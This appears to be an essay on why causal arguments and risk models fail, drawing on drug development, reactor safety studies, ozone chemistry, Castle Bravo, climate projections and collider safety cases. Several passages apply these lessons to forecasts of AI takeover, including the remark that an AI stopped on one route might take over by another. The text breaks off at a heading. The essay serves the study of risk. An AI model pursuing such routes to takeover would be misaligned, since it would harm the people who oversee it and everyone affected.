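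Drug development can give a success rate for causal arguments, which a single disaster can't. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) describes how drug researchers now usually start by picking out a component of the disease process and then make a compound to act on it. Nearly every new drug therefore begins as a causal argument. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval. Specialists believed these arguments and companies staked large sums on them, usually after the drugs had passed tests in cells and animals.

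The 10% is only a rough guide to how often the arguments are right. Companies abandon some drugs because of side effects or poor sales prospects, even though the drugs may affect the disease as expected. And approval doesn't prove that an argument was right, since the FDA had approved encainide and flecainide.

Minikel and colleagues wanted to know whether evidence from human genetics improves the odds. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active. If they also get a disease more or less often than other people, a drug that acts on the same protein may well affect the disease. For example, people with overactive versions of the gene PCSK9 have very high cholesterol and a high risk of heart disease. This discovery led two companies to launch drugs that block the PCSK9 protein.

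The study used a commercial database of drug programmes to list 29,476 pairs, each made up of a drug's target and the disease it was meant to treat. Minikel and colleagues compared these with 81,939 known links between genes and diseases or other traits. They counted a pair as having genetic support if someone had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs. For each phase of clinical testing they then calculated

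relative success = (X₁ / N₁) ÷ (X₀ / N₀)

where N₁ is the number of genetically supported pairs that reached the phase, X₁ is the number of those that went on to the next one, and N₀ and X₀ are the same counts for pairs without support. Multiplying the ratios for all the phases gave 2.6, so drug ideas with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market.

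About 7% of the pairs in clinical testing had genetic support. If the overall success rate is 10%, a ratio of 2.6 implies a success rate of roughly 9% without support and 23% with it, so about three in four of the better-supported arguments still fail. These figures are approximate because the 10% comes from other studies that count programmes differently.

The ratio varied with the type of genetic evidence. It rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from inherited disorders caused by a single known gene. It was lower for genome-wide association studies, in which researchers scan the DNA of many people for variants that are slightly more common in those with a disease. Such a study often links a stretch of DNA to a disease without showing which gene is responsible, and the ratio improved as researchers became surer of the gene. The size of the variant's effect made no clear difference.

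Hindsight could bias these results, because most of the genetic evidence turned up after the drug programmes had begun, and a successful drug might have drawn researchers' attention to its gene. For a fairer test, King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, took the genetic evidence that an earlier study had collected by 2013 and checked which of 5,513 pairs had moved forward by 2018. Evidence from single-gene disorders still predicted success. Evidence from association studies did not clearly predict it, though in the complete data it predicted success well where the variant probably altered the protein.

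Genetic evidence probably helps because it captures more of a protein's effects on a disease. Someone born with an unusual version of a protein has lived with it for decades, so whether they get the disease reflects every pathway the protein affects, including undiscovered ones, whereas the heartbeat argument covered only one pathway. Consistent with this, genetic support made the most difference in the second and third phases of testing, which test whether a drug works, and the least in the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Genetic evidence can't show what a drug does to other proteins, which may be one reason so many genetically supported drugs fail.

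### What a strong causal argument needs

Aronson, Auker‐Howlett and colleagues think doctors should take mechanisms more seriously, and *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* (2020) sets out what they consider good evidence for one. They want researchers to demonstrate each key part of a mechanism in several kinds of tissue and in several species. They also want researchers to use different methods, such as different drugs and animals that lack the relevant gene, because a fault in one method is unlikely to affect all the others. The table below gives four of their requirements, each with a case that fell short of it. Three of the cases concern MERS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus.

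| Requirement | A case that fell short |
| --- | --- |
| Boosting or blocking each part changes what comes after it | Nobody had shown that suppressing extra heartbeats changed the number of deaths |
| The effect occurs at doses a patient could have | Interferon on its own stopped the MERS virus only at concentrations that doctors can't reach in patients |
| The test animals resemble people in the relevant way | Interferon combined with another drug, ribavirin, helped rhesus macaques, but macaques get only mild MERS, without the severe lung damage |
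| Someone has considered the drug's other effects | Mycophenolic acid stopped the virus in the laboratory but also suppresses the immune system, and infected marmosets were more likely to die when they received it |

Sometimes two known pathways suggest opposite effects. The virus behind COVID-19 enters cells by attaching to a protein called ACE-2, and some blood-pressure drugs increase the amount of it, which might make the illness worse. But ACE-2 also protects the lungs, so the same drugs might make the illness milder. Doctors couldn't tell from the pathways alone which effect was stronger, so they needed data from patients. Early studies suggested that the drugs helped, and later ones found no link either way.

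Maziarz and Stencel (2022) conclude in *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* that a causal argument is easier to refute than to establish. Their example is hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that stopped the COVID-19 virus in laboratory cells but did not help patients in the larger, better-run trials. They argue that later, negative laboratory evidence deserved more trust than the earlier positive results. That makes sense, because a causal argument fails if any of its steps is false, and confirming one step provides little evidence for the others.

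### Mechanisms beside trials

These requirements belong to a long dispute over evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks medical evidence mainly by study design. It puts randomised trials near the top and ranks mechanisms low or leaves them out. Howick broadly defends this caution. We rarely know all the pathways that a drug affects, and even familiar ones can surprise us. One review lists 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Doctors also don't need to know a treatment's mechanism to use it successfully. They used aspirin for a century before anyone found out how it relieves pain. In the 19th century Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly fevers after childbirth, but other doctors rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it, and mothers continued to die from these fevers.

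Howick accepts a causal argument as sufficient evidence only when researchers have identified the mechanisms between treatment and outcome, know how these respond to the treatment, and have allowed for their complexity and the role of chance. The argument for treating goitre with radiotherapy meets this standard, and it is also very short. Clinical studies had already confirmed that the radiotherapy shrank goitres and rarely did serious harm, so researchers only had to infer that people breathe better through a wider windpipe.

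The opposing camp wants to use knowledge of mechanisms alongside trials. In *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, Auker‐Howlett and Wilde (2019) borrow a comparison with reinforced concrete, in which steel resists tension and concrete resists compression. A trial measures the total effect, including effects through unknown pathways, but its result may be a fluke or may not apply to other patients. Knowing the mechanism can help with both problems. Maziarz and Stencel counted 168 active or planned trials of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about eight would show an effect even if the drug did nothing.

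One of Howick's own examples is a study of prayer. In 2000 a researcher randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, arranged prayers for half of them, and found that this half had spent significantly less time in hospital. Most people reject this result because a prayer can't shorten a hospital stay that ended years earlier, which is a judgement about mechanisms. Howick replies that people can reject it without that judgement because of the study's weaknesses, such as its tiny effects and the likelihood of chance findings when researchers measure many outcomes.

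A causal argument can fail even when a plausible mechanism and observational data both support it. Hormone replacement therapy after the menopause had a plausible mechanism for benefit, since oestrogen improves blood fats, and large observational studies found that women who took it lived longer. A randomised trial then found more heart disease, stroke and breast cancer among women taking it. The earlier studies had already shown that women who took hormones were also less likely to die by homicide. Hormones can't explain that, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

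Sung and Holman (2023), in *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, point out that both critics and supporters of mechanistic evidence cite CAST. Howick reads it as a warning against such evidence, while supporters say that doctors hadn't examined the mechanism carefully enough. Since anyone can explain a result once it is known, Sung and Holman suggest that people commit to a position beforehand, and they offer aducanumab as a test. This Alzheimer's drug clears deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because the drug appeared to be failing, then reanalysed the data and found a benefit in one of them. The FDA's advisers opposed approval, but the agency approved the drug in June 2021, partly because it removed amyloid.

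Sung and Holman expected aducanumab to be withdrawn eventually, but they thought that people who weigh mechanisms alongside trials should expect it to succeed. In 2024 Biogen gave up the drug, citing business reasons, and ended the follow-up trial that could have settled the question, so even in medicine forecasts sometimes go untested.

### Where no trial will follow

Readers can ask the same questions about any AI takeover argument that they would ask about a medical one: which steps have been tested by experiment, whether the tests resembled the real case, and what else might push the outcome the other way. For example, AI could speed up both dangerous research and safety research. As with ACE-2, knowing that both effects exist doesn't show which is larger.

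Optimistic arguments need the same scrutiny. Someone who says that a training method will keep a very powerful AI under control is claiming, much like a drug company, that changing one part of a complicated system will improve the final outcome, with no side effect that cancels the benefit. The track record of drugs is a good reason to doubt such claims until someone has tested the whole system.

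The 10% figure doesn't apply to forecasts about AI. A drug has to meet a narrow requirement, helping patients without harming them too much, and nobody has counted how often arguments that predict a disaster prove right. A drug that can't reach its target in the body won't work, but an AI that can't take over by one route might still do so by another. A reader who finds a flaw in one takeover scenario should therefore lower the overall probability only by the amount that scenario contributed.

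Experiments on today's AI systems can test some of the steps in a causal argument, but then someone has to argue that future systems will behave the same way. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, discuss a similar problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good guide to people, we need to know that the relevant mechanism works the same way in people, and if we knew that, we would hardly need to study rats. Steel suggests comparing only the stages of the mechanism where rats and people are likely to differ. Howick and colleagues reply that finding and checking those stages still requires studies of people. Researchers can't do the equivalent studies on an AI that doesn't exist yet.

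The problem is worse when the mechanism depends on how people behave. A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu cut severe malnutrition among young children by a third or more, but a similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. The Bangladesh programme taught mothers about nutrition, but in many households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran the kitchen. Families also gave the extra food to other relatives. The biology was much the same in both places, but the plan failed in Bangladesh because of who controlled the food. Forecasts of AI takeover depend on what companies, governments and the public will do, so they can go wrong in the same way even if the technical part is right.

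The comparison between medicine and AI is weakest on how mistakes get corrected. Before CAST, doctors who prescribed the drugs could watch the extra beats disappear from the monitor, which seemed to confirm the theory. They learned it was wrong only when the trial compared deaths among patients who got the drugs with deaths among similar patients who didn't. Nobody can run that comparison for AI takeover, so experts could go on believing a false argument about it indefinitely. This is a particular problem for very confident forecasts. If someone puts the risk at one in a million because of a causal argument, the chance that the argument is wrong must also be tiny, and drug developers are wrong most of the time even with laboratory and animal tests.

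## Models that left something out: ozone, reactors, weapons and climate

Drug companies can test a drug on patients before they sell it. Nobody can run several thousand reactors for a decade to measure how often they melt down, or try out a century of emissions in advance, so governments rely on models. A model here is a causal argument with numbers in it, usually worked out on a computer. Like the argument about extra heartbeats, it can be wrong because it leaves something out.

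### Why nobody can verify a model of an open system

The US government once had to judge whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste for thousands of years. Much of the evidence came from models of how water moves through rock, which modellers often described as "verified" or "validated". In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to both words. They argue that a model can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the model can affect the result. A mountain is not a closed system, so by their argument a model of Yucca Mountain can't be verified.

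Their example is a scientist who promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the scientist's mother has died. The promise was sincere, but it left out something nobody was thinking about.

Groundwater models leave things out for more ordinary reasons. Modellers need to know how easily water flows through every part of the rock, but they can measure this in only a few places, and drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere would change the rock. The measurements are also on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks, which may be kilometres across.

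A good match with past data is only limited reassurance, because modellers usually get it by adjusting the uncertain inputs until the output fits. Several different models may fit equally well, and a faulty model can look correct if two mistakes cancel out. Modellers often fit a model to half the data and test it on the other half. But Oreskes and colleagues report that the model usually does badly on the test and modellers then adjust the inputs again, so the second half becomes part of the fitting too. They also cite a review of five groundwater models, none of which had predicted later events accurately.

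Oreskes and colleagues accept that by this standard nobody can verify any claim about the natural world, so their argument doesn't separate good models from bad ones. Rykiel (1996) describes a similar confusion in ecology, where some authors consider validation essential and others consider it impossible. The 1994 paper's alternative, confirmation, is more useful and comes in degrees. A model deserves more trust when it passes many different kinds of test, including tests in conditions unlike those it was designed for, because failures there show where it stops working.

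### Ozone: the right cause and the wrong forecast

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there knocks chlorine atoms off them, and the chlorine attacks ozone (O₃):

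Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland were right about the cause of ozone loss, but estimates of its size were much less reliable. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979 and at only 2% to 4% in 1984, after chemists had remeasured some of the reactions. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station in October, during the Antarctic spring, had fallen by about a third between the 1960s and 1984. The models had predicted a small, gradual loss, and none had predicted a hole over Antarctica.

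Modellers had included reactions between gases but not reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two compounds that don't destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and the two compounds react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. Chemists worked out most of this within a couple of years, and in 1987 researchers flew aircraft into the hole and confirmed that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

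Satellite instruments had recorded the clouds by 1982, and chemists knew that surfaces can speed up reactions, so a reviewer could have asked why the models left out reactions on the clouds' surfaces. Guessing the size of the effect would have been much harder. The hole itself was easier to find, since a NASA satellite had been measuring it for several years. But people trusted the expected range enough to doubt the measurements, so the software flagged such low readings as probable errors, and the British team published first.

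The Academy's figure was most reassuring the year before Farman's report, an uncomfortable fact for anyone who relies on the latest estimate.

### Reactors: failures that happen together

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show that serious accidents were very unlikely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the Commission's first attempts. One estimate, based on the little operating experience available, showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another, which added a good deal of judgement, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. The Commission's staff considered the estimates useless.

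The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was a far more serious effort, involving sixty people over three years, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. They used fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards. For a reactor's core to melt, both the normal and emergency cooling have to fail. The analysts traced the possible causes of each failure down to single valves and pumps, whose failure rates engineers can measure. They combined these rates and estimated the chance of a melted core at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought their accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

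Combining component failure rates is risky because components can fail together. Suppose a plant has two pumps and each fails on one occasion in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail on one occasion in a million. But if a flood knocks out both on one occasion in 10,000, both fail about a hundred times as often, and no amount of testing the pumps separately would reveal this.

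General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

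By 2011 there was a record to compare with the 1975 estimate. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, count three to five cases of core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 years of reactor operation worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima, which counts as one disaster or three reactors. That rate is 4 to 10 times the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000 a year. If the estimate were right, the expected number of cases would be 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 1% to 4%.

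That comparison is a bit unfair to Rasmussen's team, which studied only American water-cooled reactors, because Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. The United States has had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in well over 4,000 reactor-years. If the study's central estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year were right, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been roughly one in five. The top of the study's range, one in 4,000, fits the worldwide record fairly well. So the central estimate was probably too low, but readers who took the stated uncertainty seriously would not have been badly misled.

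Three to five accidents are too few to support a firm conclusion, as Sornette and colleagues say, so they also looked at 99 smaller incidents that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The chance that an incident costs at least S dollars follows

P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^0.7

where C is a constant. On this curve a loss ten times larger is only about five times rarer. Standard safety models made losses above a billion dollars look about a hundred times rarer than they were. After Chernobyl the number of incidents fell by about 70%, but the proportion that grew into large ones didn't clearly change, which suggests that operators had become better at preventing trouble than at containing it. *Exploring the limits* blames the models for treating a plant as a single reactor cut off from its surroundings. At Fukushima one tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors at once.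 *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies almost always find that such models understate the risk.

Hanauer had warned before the study began that analysts couldn't be sure they had considered every kind of failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, describes an outside review that praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for its "soothing tones". The Commission disowned the summary in early 1979. The Three Mile Island accident two months later restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident.

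The fault trees were better at showing where a plant was weak than at predicting how often it would fail. The original failure estimates are hard to score because owners can fix the weaknesses the trees reveal. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reassessed two of the same plants about 15 years later, the estimated risk had fallen, partly because equipment and procedures had changed and partly because the methods had improved.

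### Castle Bravo: a failure with the wrong explanation

On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, according to the laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

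For decades the standard explanation was that the designers had overlooked a reaction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of risky physics experiments, gives a version of this explanation. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as useless. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7, also producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to make more.

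The story fits what physicists knew at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the rate of this reaction at about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, a Los Alamos report gave an almost correct rate.

But the explanation is false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that lithium-7 adds little to Bravo's yield in modern Los Alamos calculations. Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with its own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, but few records survive and the real cause may never be known.

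A reviewer in 1954 could have correctly pointed out that nobody had measured the lithium-7 reaction properly, but correcting the figure would hardly have improved the forecast. Insisting on a wide margin would have been more useful, since Castle Bravo was the first American test of a bomb with solid lithium fuel. Lessons drawn from failures can also be wrong, because an explanation of why a model failed is another causal argument. The lithium-7 explanation was widely accepted for about 70 years before modern calculations contradicted it.

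The fallout was easier to foresee. In 1952 the Americans had exploded another large hydrogen bomb on a coral reef, and many planners believed that it had produced very little fallout. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *Castle Bravo revisited* that the wind had carried the fallout over the open sea, while the only monitoring seems to have been on islands. Anyone could have caught this mistake by asking where the instruments were.

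### Climate: good forecasts, sometimes for bad reasons

Climate models have a much better record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that the gap between projected and observed warming was small enough to be due to uncertainty.

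A climate projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller expected. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, which is the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. They calculated

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

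where 3.7 is the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The result is the warming one would expect by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The most famous projection came from James Hansen and colleagues in 1988 and featured in testimony to Congress. The scenario they called most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But it also assumed that forcing would rise 27% faster than it did, mainly because it overestimated methane and gases such as CFCs, which the treaty to protect the ozone layer later restricted. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming for the forcing it was given, an error that can fall within the uncertainty of the observations.

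Some earlier projections did well by luck. Several modellers in the 1970s assumed that the air would warm immediately, ignoring the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made their models too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. These mistakes roughly cancelled out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, one projection from 1970 scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for its response to forcing. Oreskes and colleagues had warned about this kind of cancellation. Someone who checked only the temperatures in 2000 would have concluded that the model was excellent, even though a reviewer could have named both omissions in 1970.

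Even so, these were real forecasts, made when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades, and most of them were good. They probably did better than the ozone models because they were predicting something easier. The planet's average temperature depends mainly on how much energy comes in and goes out, which physicists understand well. Local surprises tend to average out in a global figure, but the ozone hole was itself a local surprise. Success at predicting the global average is therefore weaker evidence that a model can predict rainfall in a particular country.

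Putting in the actual emissions is a fair way to test the physics, and it suits governments that want to know what will happen with and without cuts. It helps less with a forecast of AI takeover, which usually has to include what companies and governments will choose to do.

### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Risk reports give a probability that holds only if the model behind it is good enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. Then

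P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks the catastrophe very unlikely, say one in a thousand. The total is

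(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. If the report's estimate had been 10%, the same doubts would barely have changed it. They would lower an estimate very close to 100%.

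To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, all of which have to be adequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. Castle Bravo is their example of a failed model. They give the lithium explanation, which was accepted in 2008, but the model failed whatever the reason. A calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

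They then looked for error rates. Journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though patients' lives may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

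None of these rates measures quite the right thing. Most errors in a paper don't overturn its conclusion, and physicists who spend months on a safety report should be more careful than staff on a busy hospital ward. On the other hand, retraction rates miss the many flawed papers that are never retracted. One in a thousand is therefore a rough guess, but the true rate would have to be about a thousand times lower for the second term in the example to be as small as the report's own figure.

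### The safety case for particle colliders

Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of the same. Physicists argued that the probability was very small, mainly because the Moon has survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays (fast particles from space) at higher energies than any collider can reach.

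That argument has a gap, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Moon without reacting, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. A 1999 paper tried to close it by considering collisions between cosmic rays in empty space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and make them explode. The paper concluded from the number of exploding stars astronomers see that the risk was below two in a billion per year of collider operation.

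The paper needed about 30 steps to reach its estimate of the risk. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that estimate.

The safety argument did contain a different kind of mistake. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if such disasters were common, the few remaining observers would see their own planet intact and feel just as reassured. Experts had missed this flaw in an important argument, but its conclusion held. After correcting for the effect, Tegmark and Bostrom still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

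At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the worry was black holes. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered a series of arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail:

1. Several theories imply that any black hole small enough to come from the collider would evaporate at once.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would also have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and these would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Physicists don't expect a black hole that can't evaporate to be able to shed its charge.
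3. If a black hole were both stable and neutral, it might grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first. If it grew faster than that, black holes made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Astronomers can see that these stars last far too long for that.

If each of the three arguments has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a one in a thousand chance of a mistake that affects all three, such as a misunderstanding about cosmic rays, the chance that all three fail is about one in a thousand. A reactor's two pumps have the same weakness if one flood can disable both. Extra arguments help most when they come from different people and rest on different evidence.

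Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰. It objects that the chance of this figure being wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. The objection is clearly right, because even if each of the three arguments had only an independent one in a million chance of being flawed, the probability of all three failing would be 10⁻¹⁸.

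Ord and colleagues worked out what the collider's defenders would have to show. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of destroying the Earth, which then had 6.5 billion people, would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They could find no good reason to be that confident and asked for more analysis, with one team estimating the risk objectively and another trying to show that there was a danger. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this doesn't settle the argument, because Ord and colleagues also thought a disaster very unlikely.

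### When the remaining risk is a guess

The weak point in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Here is the one-in-a-billion report again with different guesses:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

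The last total is 50,000 times the first, even though the report is the same in every row. A critic can fairly say that the formula replaces a careful calculation with a guess.

The guess may also be badly biased. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Knowing little about an event is a poor reason to think it likely, and people who try to be modest can greatly overestimate rare events.

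Ord and colleagues admit that they have little idea how likely a collider disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed. Their best reply is that anyone who ignores this probability is still assuming a value for it. Someone who accepts a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, but still takes the one in a billion estimate at face value, is assuming that the risk given a flaw is well below one in a million, and needs a reason for such a strong claim.

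Sometimes there is a reason. One way to find it is to imagine that the report has been withdrawn and ask what the rest of the evidence suggests. Without the 30-step paper on strangelets, we would still have the evidence from the Moon's survival, though that evidence has a gap. Without any scientific report on dropping a pencil, we would still know of no way for a falling pencil to end the world, and have no reason to think that dropping it is more dangerous than holding on to it. For a new kind of technology, there may be much less other evidence.

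The formula also applies to *Probing the Improbable*, since its own argument might be wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. The combined estimate is then about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the original.

A different worry is that anyone could block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster, since even a tiny probability of it would seem to justify stopping. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It also compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned of the danger without large trials to give them a probability. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to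 decide with whatever rough estimates they have.

Arguments about AI are much less secure than arguments about colliders. They have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, and even the causal arguments behind new drugs mostly fail. Suppose a forecaster argues that the risk of extinction from AI is one in a million, and a reader gives the argument a generous 80% chance of being sound. If the reader thinks the risk is at least one in 200,000 when the argument fails, most of the total risk comes from that possibility. The same calculation applies to an argument that extinction is 95% likely. If that argument has an even chance of being flawed, it contributes 47.5 percentage points, and the rest is half the probability the reader would give extinction if the argument were wrong. The formula moves both forecasts towards the reader's fallback probability, but it can't determine what that probability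 should be.

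## Coherence checks: testing forecasts against one another

Ord and colleagues' formula can also show that someone's numbers contradict one another. Anyone who gives a safety argument a 20% chance of being flawed, and puts the risk of disaster at one in 1,000 if it is, can't also put the total risk at one in a million, because the possible flaw alone contributes one in 5,000. A reader can spot this contradiction without waiting to see whether a disaster happens. Statisticians call a set of probabilities coherent if they obey the laws of probability.

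### Why incoherent probabilities contain an error

Most coherence checks come from three rules:

1. Sum: if exactly one of several things must happen, their probabilities add up to 1. The simplest case is an event and its opposite.
2. Conjunction: two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.
3. Conditional: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Someone who gives human-level AI by 2040 a 30% chance, and an AI takeover a 20% chance if that happens, has to give the two together 6%.

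The usual argument that breaking these rules is a real fault relies on bets. For example, a forecaster might give rain tomorrow a 50% chance and no rain a 60% chance, and be willing to trade at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for 50 cents, and another that pays $1 if it stays dry, for 60 cents. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends $1.10, gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can make one against a set of probabilities if and only if they are incoherent.

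Few people will bet on extinction, but the same fault shows up in Brier scores. The nearest coherent pair to 50% and 60% is 45% and 55%:

| | Total penalty for 50% and 60% | Total penalty for 45% and 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It rains | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| It stays dry | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The coherent pair has a lower total penalty whether or not it rains, though only by 0.005. Only the total is guaranteed to improve. If it rains, the penalty on the rain forecast alone rises from 0.25 to 0.3025.

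Being coherent is also much easier than being right. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Ten checks for AI forecasters

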